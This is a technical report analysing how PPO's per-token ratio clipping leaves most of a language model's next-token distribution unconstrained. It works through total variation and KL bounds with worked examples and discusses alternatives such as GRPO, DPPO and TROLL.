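# How much PPO's per-token ratio clipping leaves unconstrained in a language model's vocabulary

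## What does PPO's clipping check, and what does a trust region require?

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is an algorithm for reinforcement learning, which improves a system by letting it act, scoring the results and making the higher-scoring actions more likely. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues at OpenAI introduced PPO in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. Developers of large language models later adopted it for fine-tuning. The model writes responses, a reward signal scores them, and PPO uses the scores to adjust the model's weights. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calls PPO the de facto standard for this work.

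In each round of PPO, a fixed copy of the model, the behaviour policy μ, generates a batch of text. The algorithm then takes several gradient steps on that batch, and each step moves the model in training, the new policy π, further from μ. The further π moves, the less reliable the old samples become for estimating its performance. A trust region is the set of new policies close enough to μ for those estimates to remain reliable.

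PPO's safeguard, called clipping, uses the probability of only one token at each position in the text, although a language model spreads its probability over 100,000 tokens or more. Papers on language-model training nevertheless commonly present clipping as a way of staying inside a trust region.

### Next-token prediction as a policy

A token is a unit of text, often a word or a piece of one. Given a prefix s (the prompt plus the tokens generated so far), a language model computes one number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits z into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

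π(y | s) = exp(z_y) / Σ_v exp(z_v)

The sampler draws one token from this distribution and appends it to the prefix, and the model then computes a new distribution from the longer prefix. In reinforcement learning terms, the prefix is the state, the tokens are the actions, and the model is the policy, which assigns a probability to each action in each state. Qi and colleagues use this setup, as do Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) in *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*.

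The action set, which is the model's vocabulary, is large. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives 201,088 tokens for both models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports keeping the vocabulary at 128K. For Qwen3.6-27B, *Universal Byte-Level Encoding* (2026) reports a padded vocabulary of 248,320 in the official configuration file and 248,044 tokens in the public tokenizer files. Vocabularies have grown since 2019, when GPT-2 had about 50K tokens, according to *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026).

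Most of those tokens are very unlikely after any given prefix. Suppose that token A has probability 0.60, B has 0.30, C has 0.05, and 99,997 other tokens share the remaining 0.05 evenly, so each has a probability of about five in ten million. Softmax probabilities are positive and sum to one, so none of them can change alone. If A gains 0.05, the other tokens together lose 0.05, but that loss can be divided among them in many ways.

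### The clipped objective

Let y be the token that the sampler drew. PPO compares its new probability with its old one by taking the ratio r = π(y | s) / μ(y | s). If the sampler drew A and training has since raised A from 0.60 to 0.66, then r is 1.1. The second ingredient is the advantage Â, an estimate of how much better than expected the sampled token or response turned out. For each sampled token PPO then tries to maximise

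min( r·Â, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·Â )

where the clip function returns r itself if r lies between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and otherwise returns the nearer endpoint. The clip range ε is a setting that the developer picks; Schulman and colleagues suggested 0.2.

Multiplying the advantage Â by r makes it possible to evaluate the new policy π using samples from the old policy μ. Averaged over draws from μ, r·Â equals the sum of π(y)·Â(y) over all tokens, which is the new policy's expected advantage at that prefix. Without a clip or penalty, this objective rewards ever larger changes in r, upward without limit for a token with a positive advantage and down to zero for one with a negative advantage. Schulman and colleagues tested this on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. Training without a clip or penalty averaged −0.39, worse than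 a random policy, while clipping with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82.

*The Clipping Function in PPO* (Liu, 2026) shows that PPO's clipped objective can be written more simply as min(r·Â, Â + ε|Â|), so the clip caps how much the objective can gain from changing a token's probability. With an advantage of 1 and ε = 0.2, raising the token's probability increases the objective until r·Â reaches 1.2. With an advantage of −1, the cap is −0.8, which r·Â reaches when the token's probability has fallen by a fifth from its old value.

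The clip range is a relative limit, so the absolute change it permits depends on the token's starting probability. In the example distribution, the interval from 0.8 to 1.2 allows A a probability between 0.48 and 0.72 and C one between 0.04 and 0.06, but it allows one of the rare tokens to move by only about one ten-millionth in either direction (own arithmetic).

### The clip as a switch on the gradient

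Training follows the gradient of the objective. Once the cap applies, small changes in r no longer change the objective, so the token contributes no gradient. Qi and colleagues therefore write the clip as a mask, a factor of 0 or 1 on each token's term. Mao and colleagues define the mask as 1 if Â(r − 1) ≤ 0 or |r − 1| ≤ ε, and 0 otherwise.

| | r below 1 − ε | r within the clip range | r above 1 + ε |
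|---|---|---|---|
| Positive advantage | gradient on, raises r | gradient on, raises r | gradient off |
| Negative advantage | gradient off | gradient on, lowers r | gradient on, lowers r |

The two "off" cells are the cases where a token's ratio has already moved more than ε from 1 in the direction its advantage favours. If the ratio has moved the other way, as when a token with a positive advantage has lost probability, the gradient stays on and pushes the ratio back.

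Setting a token's gradient to zero doesn't prevent its ratio from moving further. For a positive advantage, as Liu points out, every ratio from 1 + ε upward attains the maximum, so with ε = 0.2 a ratio of 12 scores the same as a ratio of 1.2. The ratio can easily keep growing after the token's own gradient reaches zero, because all tokens share the same network weights and the other tokens in the batch keep changing them. Whether clipping zeroes a gradient also depends on the ratio before the step, so a token at r = 1.19 with a positive advantage still gets its full gradient, however far the step then moves the ratio.

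Liu gives reasons to expect moderate ratios in practice. Optimisation starts from r = 1, updates for different tokens interact through the shared network, and many runs add a separate penalty on change. He also proves that if the advantage of the same action in the same state is sometimes positive and sometimes negative, the average clipped objective has its optimum inside the clip range. This result probably helps less with language models, because a prefix of several hundred tokens rarely occurs twice in a batch, so a token sampled after it usually has only one advantage, with one sign. In Liu's analysis, the optimum can also fall outside the clip range when probabilities are required to sum to one.

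The mask also depends on only one token per prefix. Suppose the sampler drew A, and the new policy leaves A's probability at 0.60 while B's falls from 0.30 to 0.05 and C's rises from 0.05 to 0.30. The ratio is 1, and the objective has the same value as if nothing had changed, because it contains no term for B or C at this prefix. But the model is now six times as likely to generate C from this prefix.

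### GRPO keeps the clip

Many language-model runs use a variant of PPO called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. PPO usually trains a second network, the value model, to predict rewards, and derives the advantage from those predictions. The value model is typically about as large as the language model itself. GRPO replaces it by sampling a group of responses to the same prompt, subtracting the group's average reward from each response's reward, and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one response in four earns a reward of 1 and the other three earn 0, the successful one gets an advantage of about 1.73 and the others about −0.58 (own arithmetic). In the basic version, every token in a response gets the same advantage.

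GRPO uses this advantage in PPO's min-and-clip expression for each token, so the clip fails to limit the same things in both methods. Mao and colleagues note that GRPO changes the advantage estimate but keeps the same one-sided clipping. *OR Else* (2026), which proposes a replacement for the clip, treats the advantage estimator and the policy loss as separate design choices.

GRPO's objective also includes a penalty on divergence from a reference model, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. This penalty doesn't supply the missing check on the rest of the vocabulary, because it doesn't measure distance from the behaviour policy that generated the batch. In *DeepSeekMath*, the estimate of the divergence also uses only the sampled token's probability under the two models.

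That paper's own training run shows how little the clip may have to do. The model made a single update after each round of sampling. With one update per batch, π and μ are still identical when the algorithm computes the gradient, every ratio is 1, and the mask has nothing to switch off. Whatever limited the size of that step, such as the learning rate of one millionth, it was not the clip. (In many current systems one piece of software generates the text and another computes the gradients. Qi and colleagues show that the two can assign different probabilities even with identical weights, so some ratios may differ from 1 before any training step.)

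### Distances between whole distributions

A measure of how far a whole distribution has moved must cover every token. Two common ones are total variation (TV) and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. TV is half the sum of |π − μ| over all tokens, which equals the share of probability that has moved. The sum is halved because probability that leaves one token arrives at another and would otherwise count twice. The KL divergence is the average of log(μ/π) under μ.

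A three-token vocabulary is enough to compute both. Here, C and the rare tokens from the earlier example are treated as one token, "other", with a combined probability of 0.10.

| Token | Old probability μ | New probability π | Absolute change | Ratio r | Distance of r from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Other | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 1.6 | 0.6 |

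The absolute changes add up to 0.24, so the total variation is 0.12, which is the probability that B lost and the other two gained. The KL divergence is 0.60·log(0.60/0.66) + 0.30·log(0.30/0.18) + 0.10·log(0.10/0.16), or about 0.049 with natural logarithms.

Total variation (TV) depends only on how much probability moves, while KL divergence also depends on how large the probabilities were to begin with. Moving 0.05 from A to B, again starting from the old probabilities, gives a TV of 0.05 and a KL divergence of about 0.006. Moving 0.05 from "other" to A instead gives the same TV but a KL divergence of about 0.021, because "other" loses half its probability (own arithmetic). A limit on KL still implies a limit on TV. By Pinsker's inequality, which *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) applies to reinforcement learning, TV is at most the square root of half the KL divergence. A limit on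 TV does not imply a limit on KL, because a rare token can lose nearly all its probability while TV stays close to zero.

Two years before PPO, Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) built an algorithm, TRPO, on these measures in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*. They started from a weakness in estimates like r·Â, which score the new policy in the states the old policy visited, although a changed policy visits different states. In a language model, changing an early token's probabilities changes which prefixes come up later, and the batch may contain no text from those prefixes. The estimate remains reliable as long as the two policies choose similarly. Their theory states this condition as a limit on total variation, and its performance guarantee weakens as total variation grows.

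Read strictly, that theory requires a limit on the KL divergence in every state. Schulman and colleagues judged so many constraints impractical, so TRPO limits the average KL divergence over the visited states to a threshold δ. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) uses the name "trust region" for the set of policies whose average KL divergence from the current one is at most δ. Limiting the average still allows the policy to change a great deal in a few states if it barely changes in most. But within each state, the divergence covers all the actions, regardless of which one was sampled.

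PPO gave this up for simplicity. The 2017 paper describes TRPO as relatively complicated and as incompatible with networks that use dropout (randomly switching off units during training) or share weights between the policy and the value function. PPO needs only ordinary gradient steps and a few changed lines of code. Schulman and colleagues also tested a penalty on the KL divergence between the old and new distributions, which covers every action, but its best version averaged 0.74 on the robotics tasks, against 0.82 for the clip. For language models, there is another reason to keep the clip, because Mao and colleagues call computing the exact total variation over the full vocabulary at every token computationally prohibitive.

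### One draw from an average

The ratio and the total variation are nonetheless connected, by an identity that both Qi and colleagues and Mao and colleagues use. The proof is one line, in which each term of the sum is multiplied and divided by μ(y):

TV = ½ Σ_y |π(y) − μ(y)| = ½ Σ_y μ(y)·|π(y)/μ(y) − 1| = ½ E_{y∼μ} |r − 1|

Total variation is half the average distance of the ratio from 1, averaged over tokens drawn from the behaviour policy μ. This requires μ to be positive wherever π is, which softmax ensures. (If unlikely tokens are cut off before sampling, the average misses any probability π gives them.) The three-token table confirms the result: 0.60 × 0.1 + 0.30 × 0.4 + 0.10 × 0.6 = 0.24, and half of that is 0.12.

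PPO compares |r − 1| with ε only for the token it sampled, so Qi and colleagues describe the clip as a limit on a single-sample estimate of the total variation. In the table, the true total variation is 0.12, but the estimate depends on which token is drawn. A is drawn 60% of the time, and its ratio of 1.1, well within a clip range of 0.2, gives an estimate of 0.05. B gives an estimate of 0.20, and PPO switches the gradient off if B's advantage is negative. "Other" gives an estimate of 0.30, and PPO switches the gradient off if the advantage is positive.

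If every token in the vocabulary had a ratio within ε of 1, the average of |r − 1| could not exceed ε, and the total variation at that prefix could not exceed ε/2, or 0.10 for the usual setting of ε = 0.2 (own arithmetic). That would be a fairly tight trust region for the prefix. PPO checks the ratio of only one token out of 100,000, and the result limits the other 99,999 only through the requirement that probabilities sum to one.

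## How much probability can move when only one token's ratio is bounded?

Let p be the sampled token's probability under the behaviour policy and p′ its probability under the new policy, so that r = p′/p. The unsampled tokens together had probability 1 − p before the update and have 1 − p′ after it. The total variation distance between the two policies also depends on how the new policy divides 1 − p′ among the unsampled tokens, which p and p′ don't determine.

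The total variation is at least |p − p′|, because any probability the sampled token loses goes to other tokens, and any it gains comes from them. It equals |p − p′| if and only if no two unsampled tokens' probabilities move in opposite directions. Qi and colleagues prove this with the triangle inequality.

The upper limit is easier to find by counting the probability that stayed where it was. At each token the old and new distributions have the smaller of μ and π in common, and total variation is 1 minus the sum of these common parts. The sampled token contributes min(p, p′) to that sum. The unsampled tokens contribute almost nothing if the ones that used to be likely now have almost no probability, and tokens that had almost none now have all of it. So

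|p − p′| ≤ TV ≤ 1 − min(p, p′)

and subtracting |p − p′| from the upper limit shows that redistribution among unsampled tokens can reach 1 − max(p, p′) (own arithmetic). Qi and colleagues limit the same quantity to the average of the unsampled tokens' old and new totals, which is a little looser.

### The best and worst case for one ratio

In the running example, suppose the sampler drew A, and A's probability has since fallen from 0.60 to 0.48. Its ratio is 0.8, the lowest value inside the usual clip range. The table shows two new distributions that fit this ratio (own arithmetic).

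| Token | Old probability | All others scaled up equally | Everything to one rare token |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (sampled) | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.39 | almost 0 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.065 | almost 0 |
| One rare token | 0.0000005 | 0.00000065 | almost 0.52 |
| The other 99,996 rare tokens | 0.05 | 0.065 | almost 0 |
| Total variation | | 0.12 | almost 0.52 |

In the third column, the model gives A less probability but keeps the other tokens in the same proportions, so B is still six times as likely as C. In the last column, a token that the old model would sample about once in two million draws is now sampled more than half the time. PPO treats the two cases identically at this prefix, because A's ratio is 0.8 in both.

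If the sampler drew A, the ceiling is 0.52. If it drew C, the ceiling is 0.96, because C's probability can fall to 0.04 without leaving the clip range. Softmax keeps every probability above zero, so a model can approach these ceilings but not reach them. In this example it can come within about 0.0000005, the old probability of the one rare token.

Less extreme rearrangements can also matter. Swapping the probabilities of B and C in the earlier example left A's ratio at exactly 1 but produced a total variation of 0.25.

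In *BandPO*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose replacing PPO's clip with a separate range for each token, calculated from a limit on the divergence of the whole distribution (the trust region). They prove that a token's ratio can move furthest within this limit when all the other tokens keep their relative proportions, as in the third column. This reduces the calculation from 100,000 unknowns to one. A ratio outside the range proves that the policy has left the trust region, but the policy may also have left it when the ratio is inside the range, because the other tokens may not have kept their relative proportions.

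### The ceiling at different starting probabilities

For a clip range of ε, the lowest probability that the sampled token can have is (1 − ε)p, so the ceiling on total variation is 1 − (1 − ε)p. With ε = 0.2 it comes to the following (own arithmetic):

| Old probability of the sampled token | Lowest new probability in the clip range | Sampled-token shift | Largest redistribution among the others | Ceiling on total variation |
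|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.792 | 0.198 | 0.01 | 0.208 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 0.01 | 0.008 | 0.002 | 0.99 | 0.992 |

Bounding the sampled token's ratio constrains the whole distribution fairly well when the model was nearly certain of that token. If the token's probability was 0.99, for example, the other tokens had only 0.01 between them. The bound barely constrains the other tokens when the sampled token was unlikely.

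A smaller ε lowers the ceiling only a little, because the ceiling equals (1 − p) + εp and ε affects only the second term. Cutting ε from 0.2 to 0.01 lowers the ceiling from 0.52 to about 0.41 if the sampler drew A, and from 0.96 to about 0.95 if it drew C. Even if the sampled token's probability doesn't change, the ceiling is still 1 − p, the total probability of the other tokens. The ceiling is also 1 − p if the sampled token gains probability, however far its ratio rises, because any gain leaves that much less for the other tokens to exchange among themselves.

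These figures show how much probability can move while the sampled token's ratio stays within the clip range. Ordinary gradient steps may move far less, but PPO can also allow more, because clipping doesn't guarantee that the ratio stays in that range. In *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, Wang, He and colleagues (2019) ran PPO with an upper limit of 1.2 on standard benchmark tasks and saw ratios above 4 on almost all of them. They attribute this partly to other samples in the batch pushing clipped ratios further out. In a count over a million samples, the condition for this held 25% to 45% of the time, depending on the task.

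*You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (Sun, Kurin and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar result for a simulated four-legged robot. With ε = 0.1, the setting that gave PPO its best score there, the ratios ranged from about 0.007 to about 4.5, even though the learning rate decreased during training. A ratio of 0.007 on token A would put the ceiling at 0.996 (this report's calculation). Both results come from control tasks, so they don't show how often language-model training produces such ratios.

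### A bound on every token's ratio

If the ratio bound applies to every token in the vocabulary, not just the sampled one, total variation is at most ε/2, as noted earlier. Sun and colleagues prove a looser limit of ε under the same condition.

No general limit can be lower than ε/2. Binette (2018), in *A Note on Reverse Pinsker Inequalities*, derives the exact maximum of several divergences when all ratios lie between a lowest value m and a highest value M. For total variation it is

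(M − 1)(1 − m) / (M − m)

which for m = 1 − ε and M = 1 + ε comes to ε/2. The worst case is a distribution in which tokens holding half the probability all fall by the full 20% and the rest all rise by 20%, so that a tenth of the probability moves. The difference between the two results grows with the range. If all ratios lie between 0.5 and 2, Sun and colleagues' limit is 1, which is no limit at all, while Binette's is one third.

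Binette's general formula also gives a maximum for the KL divergence. By my calculation, it is −½ ln(1 − ε²), or about 0.02 for ε = 0.2.

| With ε = 0.2 | Ratio bounded for A only | Ratio bounded for C only | Ratio bounded for every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total variation, running example | 0.52 | 0.96 | 0.08 |
| Largest total variation, any distribution | depends on p, up to nearly 1 | depends on p, up to nearly 1 | 0.10 |
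| Largest KL divergence | none | none | about 0.02 |

The running example reaches only 0.08 in the last column because its probability doesn't split into equal halves. A has 0.60, so the other tokens together have 0.40, and at most 20% of that can move in either direction (own arithmetic).

Bounding every token's ratio in PPO would be enough to keep the total variation small, but it is far stricter than necessary. A rare token whose probability rises from five to ten in ten million has a ratio of 2 and would break the bound, although hardly any probability has moved.

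### KL divergence has no ceiling

The entries marked "none" in the table follow from a theorem by Wang and colleagues. They prove that with three or more actions, KL divergence can be arbitrarily large while the sampled action's ratio stays within the clip range. The proof picks an action that the sampler didn't draw and sends its new probability, π, to zero. That action contributes μ·log(μ/π) to the KL divergence, where μ is its probability under the sampler, and this term grows without limit as π shrinks. Wang and colleagues also prove a matching result for the Gaussian policies common in robot control.

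In the running example, suppose A stays at 0.60 and nearly all of B's 0.30 moves to C. When B's probability has fallen to one in a million, the KL divergence is about 3.7, roughly 180 times the maximum possible when every ratio is bounded. Each further tenfold fall in B's probability adds about 0.69 to the KL divergence, while the total variation stays at about 0.30 (own arithmetic).

The theorem requires three actions because with two, the sampled action's probability determines the other's. Even with two, if the sampled action's probability starts above 1/1.2, or about 0.83, it can rise to 1 without its ratio leaving the clip range, and the other's probability then falls to zero (own arithmetic).

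*Simple Policy Optimization* (2024) restates the theorem but treats total variation as a better measure than KL divergence, partly because limiting it leaves the algorithm a larger set of policies to choose from than the corresponding limit on KL. This fits TRPO's performance guarantee, which is also based on total variation. On that view, an infinite KL divergence doesn't by itself count against PPO.

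A large KL divergence can also come from changes too small to matter, because KL can be very large while total variation is close to zero. *f-Divergence Inequalities via Functional Domination* (2016) notes that bounding KL from above in terms of total variation requires a bound on the ratios. Any rare token can produce this effect in exact arithmetic, but in a real model it takes a token with appreciable probability. For a single rare token in the running example to add 0.02 to the KL divergence, its probability would have to shrink by a factor of about e^40,000, whereas B can add as much by losing a small part of its probability (own arithmetic). The ceilings on total variation therefore matter more, since all the probability on the unsampled tokens can move while r stays at 1.

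### How much of this is due to the size of the vocabulary?

If a policy has k equally likely actions and the sampled action's probability stays fixed, the policy changes most when all the remaining probability moves to one other action. That action's probability rises from 1/k to (k − 1)/k, so the total variation distance between the old and new policies is 1 − 2/k (own arithmetic).

| Number of equally likely actions | Largest total variation with r = 1 |
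|---|---|
| 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.80 |
| 18 | 0.89 |
| 100,000 | 0.99998 |

With two actions, the ratio for one determines the new probabilities of both. With three actions, up to a third of the probability can move unchecked, and with eighteen, the size of the full Atari joystick set, up to 0.89 can. Going from eighteen actions to 100,000 adds only another 0.11. In this worst-case sense, PPO's check was therefore badly incomplete long before anyone applied it to language models.

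In general, with r = 1, the largest possible total variation is 1 minus the sampled action's probability minus that of the least likely other action. It is reached by moving the probability of all the other unsampled actions to that least likely one. A language model's least likely token has negligible probability, so the maximum is approximately 1 minus the sampled token's probability, which varies enormously from one position in a text to the next. If a model with a 100,000-token vocabulary samples a token to which it gave probability 0.99, the maximum at r = 1 is 0.01, compared with 0.33 for three equally likely actions.

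In the running example, suppose C and all the rare tokens are combined into a single token with probability 0.10, which leaves a vocabulary of three, and A is held at 0.60. At most 0.30 can then move, by shifting all of B's probability to the combined token. With the full vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, at most 0.40 can move (own arithmetic). Splitting the combined token into 99,998 tokens therefore raises the maximum by a third, which is small for such a large increase in vocabulary size. A large vocabulary matters mainly because the model can spread its probability over more tokens, so the token it samples can be an unlikely one.

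### The ratio also misjudges the sampled token's own change

Clipping leaves the unsampled tokens unchecked, but Qi and colleagues stress a separate problem, which is that the ratio is a poor measure of how much probability the sampled token itself has gained or lost.

PPO can clip a small change in probability and leave a much larger one unclipped. If the probability of a rare sampled token rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, its ratio is 100, so PPO clips the update when the advantage is positive, although the token has gained less than 0.01. If the probability of a common sampled token falls from 0.99 to 0.80, its ratio is about 0.808. This is just inside a clip range of 0.8 to 1.2, so PPO doesn't clip the update, although the token has lost 0.19, about 19 times as much as the rare token gained.

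The clip range is a relative limit, so how far a token's probability can move depends on where it started. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the sampled token's shift as μ(y)·|r − 1|, where μ(y) is its old probability and r is the ratio of new to old. Li and colleagues show why no single value of ε can fix this. With ε = 0.2, a token at 0.08 can gain at most 0.016. Letting it gain 0.4 would take an ε of about 5, which would allow a token at 0.8 to gain 4.0, though it has only 0.2 left to gain. Even at ε = 0.2, the upper limit has no effect on tokens above about 0.83, because their ratio can't reach 1.2.

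An obvious remedy is to limit the change in probability directly. Qi and colleagues do this in one version of divergence proximal policy optimization (DPPO), their alternative to PPO. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026), which adopts the method, writes it as PPO's objective with ε replaced by ε/μ(y), where μ(y) is the sampled token's starting probability. The limit on the absolute change in probability is then the same for every sampled token, whatever its starting probability.

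In most of their larger training runs, Qi and colleagues limit the absolute change in a token's probability to 0.2. This still allows the fall from 0.99 to 0.80 that motivates their method, since that is a change of 0.19. The limit of 0.15 that they use elsewhere would stop it. When the absolute and ratio limits are both 0.2, the absolute limit is looser for every token, because 20% of a probability is never more than 0.2 (own arithmetic). At that setting, the method mostly lets the probabilities of rare tokens change more and does little to restrain common ones.

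An absolute limit on the sampled token's probability shift also doesn't limit how probability moves among the unsampled tokens. If the sampler drew A and the update swaps the probabilities of B and C, A's shift is 0, so the limit still allows the update. In the running example, an absolute limit of 0.2 raises the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.60 if the sampler drew A, and from 0.96 to nearly 1 if it drew C, because the limit lets A and C fall further (own arithmetic).

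The unsampled tokens also complicate the judgement that the rare token's rise is harmless. Qi and colleagues say that its contribution to total variation can be very small. The total variation at that prefix is also small if the other tokens only gave up the 0.0099 that the rare token gained, but depending on how they moved, it could be anything from 0.0099 to almost 0.9999. At the prefix where the common token fell from 0.99 to 0.80, the total variation must lie between 0.19 and 0.20 (own arithmetic for both ranges).

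## How much probability is unsampled in practice, and do repeated draws reveal it?

How much PPO leaves unconstrained in practice depends on how likely the sampled tokens usually are. We can measure this with the unsampled mass, 1 − μ(y), which is roughly the maximum total variation when the sampled token's ratio stays at 1.

The sampler draws token v with probability μ(v) and leaves 1 − μ(v) unsampled, so the average unsampled mass at a prefix is

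Σ_v μ(v)·(1 − μ(v)) = 1 − Σ_v μ(v)²

In the running example, the unsampled mass is 0.40 if the sampler draws A, 0.70 for B, 0.95 for C and almost 1 for a rare token. The average, weighted by how often each token is drawn, is 0.55 (own arithmetic). This average equals 1 − Σμ², and Σμ² is the probability that two independent draws give the same token, so prefixes where two draws nearly always agree have little unsampled mass on average.

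### Most positions are nearly certain

In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) collected more than a million tokens from Qwen3-8B as it reasoned through problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. They sampled at temperature 1.0, which leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. They computed the entropy at each position, H = −Σ μ log μ, from the token probabilities μ. Entropy is zero when the model is certain of the next token and grows as the probability spreads out. It was below 0.01 at 50.64% of positions and above 0.672 at 20%.

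The average unsampled mass at a prefix is at most 1 − e^(−H), where H is the entropy, because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, which makes Σμ² at least e^(−H). The average unsampled mass was therefore below 0.01 at half the positions and at most 0.49 at 80% of them. Even with an unsampled mass of 1 at the most uncertain fifth, the average over all positions would be at most about 0.35 (own arithmetic, assuming natural logarithms; base 2 would make the limits lower). The running example has an entropy of about 1.54, so it resembles the most uncertain fifth of positions more than a typical one.

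But those uncertain positions seem to matter most for learning. Wang and colleagues found that the tokens with the highest average entropy were often words like "however", "suppose" and "wait", where the reasoning can take different directions. Tokens with the lowest entropy were often word endings or pieces of code and formulas. When they trained the Qwen3-8B base model using only the gradients from the most uncertain 20% of positions, it did about as well as when they used every position. The 32B model scored 7.71 points higher on the 2024 problems and 11.04 points higher on the 2025 ones than it did with every position. Training on only the other 80% markedly reduced performance.

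So the average probably makes PPO's check look more effective than it is. At half the positions, the unsampled tokens hold almost no probability, but the sampled token's ratio gives the least information about the other tokens at the positions where reinforcement learning has most of its effect.

### A few plausible tokens hold most of the unsampled mass

An unsampled probability of 0.5 could belong to one likely token or be spread across 50,000 very unlikely ones. Qi and colleagues tracked the total probability of the 20 most likely tokens during a run of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward comes from a model trained to predict human preferences. That total averaged 99.4% at the start and 99.9% after 100 steps. Their RLHF experiments train Gemma-2-9B-It and Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, both already tuned to follow instructions, but they don't say in the appendix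 which model produced these two figures.

The top 20 tokens hold 99.4% of the probability on average, which leaves 0.6% for the rest of the vocabulary. Some positions may have much more than that outside the top 20, but at most 6% of positions can have over a tenth of their probability there (own arithmetic).

*TROLL* (Becker, Freymuth and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar concentration across several model families. The method replaces PPO's clip with a limit on the KL divergence of the next-token distribution. Qwen3's vocabulary has 151,936 entries, too many to store at every position, so the method keeps only the most likely tokens, stopping at 64 or when the kept tokens hold 99.999% of the probability. It kept 5 to 10 tokens on average for most of the models and tasks tested.

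Positions can also vary widely around that average. If the average is 10, as many as one position in seven could use all 64 places while the others need only one token (own arithmetic). Becker and colleagues found that a limit of 16 tokens gave poor updates, presumably because it approximated the full distributions badly. Raising the limit from 64 to 256 brought no improvement. Tokens outside the top 16 therefore seem to matter at some positions, but there was no sign that tokens outside the top 64 do.

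Base models, which have not yet been tuned to follow instructions, may have heavier tails. Yao and colleagues sampled from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base and found that 7.8% of the sampled tokens had a probability of 0.01 or less. Because a sampler draws tokens in proportion to their probability, about 7.8% of the model's probability, on average, lay on such tokens. This would be compatible with the RLHF figure even if the models were the same, because a token with probability 0.005 can still rank among the top 20. Whenever the sampler draws a token with probability 0.01 or less, at least 99% of the old distribution is unsampled.

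The running example has a heavier tail than the RLHF run, with about 5% of its probability outside the top 20 tokens compared with 0.6%. Even so, the rare tokens contribute only 0.05 to its average unsampled mass of 0.55. A, B and C contribute the other 0.50, because each goes unsampled whenever the sampler draws another token. So in practice, most of the probability that PPO leaves unchecked likely belongs to a few plausible alternatives rather than the long tail.

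Training can raise or lower this concentration, so the unsampled mass doesn't reliably fall. The top-20 share rose in the RLHF run, but in all five of Qi and colleagues' larger mathematics experiments, entropy became excessively high under GRPO with the upper clip limit raised to 1.27. Becker and colleagues, by contrast, found that Qwen3-14B kept less entropy with ordinary clipping than with their method.

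### More draws from the same prefix

Suppose the sampler drew n tokens from the same prefix and PPO checked the ratio of each one. A token with probability μ is still undrawn after n draws with probability (1 − μ)^n, so the expected mass still unsampled is

Σ_v μ(v)·(1 − μ(v))^n

In the running example it falls quickly at first and then hardly at all (own arithmetic):

| Draws | From A | From B | From C | From the rare tokens | Total still unsampled |
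|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.048 | 0.050 | 0.55 |
| 8 | under 0.001 | 0.017 | 0.033 | 0.050 | 0.10 |
| 16 | under 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.022 | 0.050 | 0.07 |
| 100 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | 0.050 | 0.05 |

Eight draws would reveal most movements among the plausible tokens. In the earlier case, where B and C swap probabilities while A stays at 0.60, a single draw misses the swap 65% of the time because only B and C have changed. Eight draws all miss it only about 3% of the time. For the rare tokens, however, it would take about 1.4 million draws to halve the unsampled mass.

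More draws also reduce how much probability can move among the undrawn tokens. If the drawn tokens had a combined probability of P before the update and P′ after it, redistribution among the remaining tokens can add at most 1 − max(P, P′) to the total variation. Once the sampler has drawn both A and B, this limit is at most 0.10, however the probabilities of A and B have changed (own arithmetic).

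### Responses soon stop sharing a prefix

GRPO samples several responses to each prompt. Qi and colleagues and Yao and colleagues both use groups of 8 or 16. These responses are certain to provide repeated draws from the same prefix only at the first token, where the prefix is the prompt alone. Once two responses differ at a token, every later token has a different prefix, even if the responses go on to use the same sentence.

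Two responses that have been identical so far draw the same next token with probability Σμ², which is about 0.45 in the running example. Suppose one position in five looks like the running example and the model is certain at all the others. The first 50 tokens then include ten uncertain positions, so two responses are still identical after them with probability 0.45 to the tenth power, or about 0.0004. A group of 16 responses contains 120 pairs, so on average about 0.04 pairs would still match (own arithmetic).

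Qi and colleagues allow responses of 8,000 or 16,384 tokens in their larger runs. If responses are anywhere near that long, a batch visits nearly all of its prefixes exactly once. Responses share a prefix longest where the model is nearly certain of the next token, but repeated draws at those positions can reveal little probability on other tokens.

Reusing a prompt later in training doesn't solve this either, because the model has changed by then and the new draws come from a different behaviour policy. Getting eight draws at every prefix would require sampling extra tokens there or computing the probabilities of more of the vocabulary directly.

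### How noisy is one draw?

With only one draw at a prefix, |r − 1| is still right on average, since its expected value is twice the total variation. Yao and colleagues also give its variance, which is

χ² − (2·TV)², where χ² = Σ_v (π(v) − μ(v))² / μ(v)

In the earlier three-token table, the total variation is 0.12 and χ² is 0.09, so the estimate from a single draw has a mean of 0.24 and a standard deviation of 0.18 (own arithmetic). One draw is noisy, but a few hundred would give a usable average.

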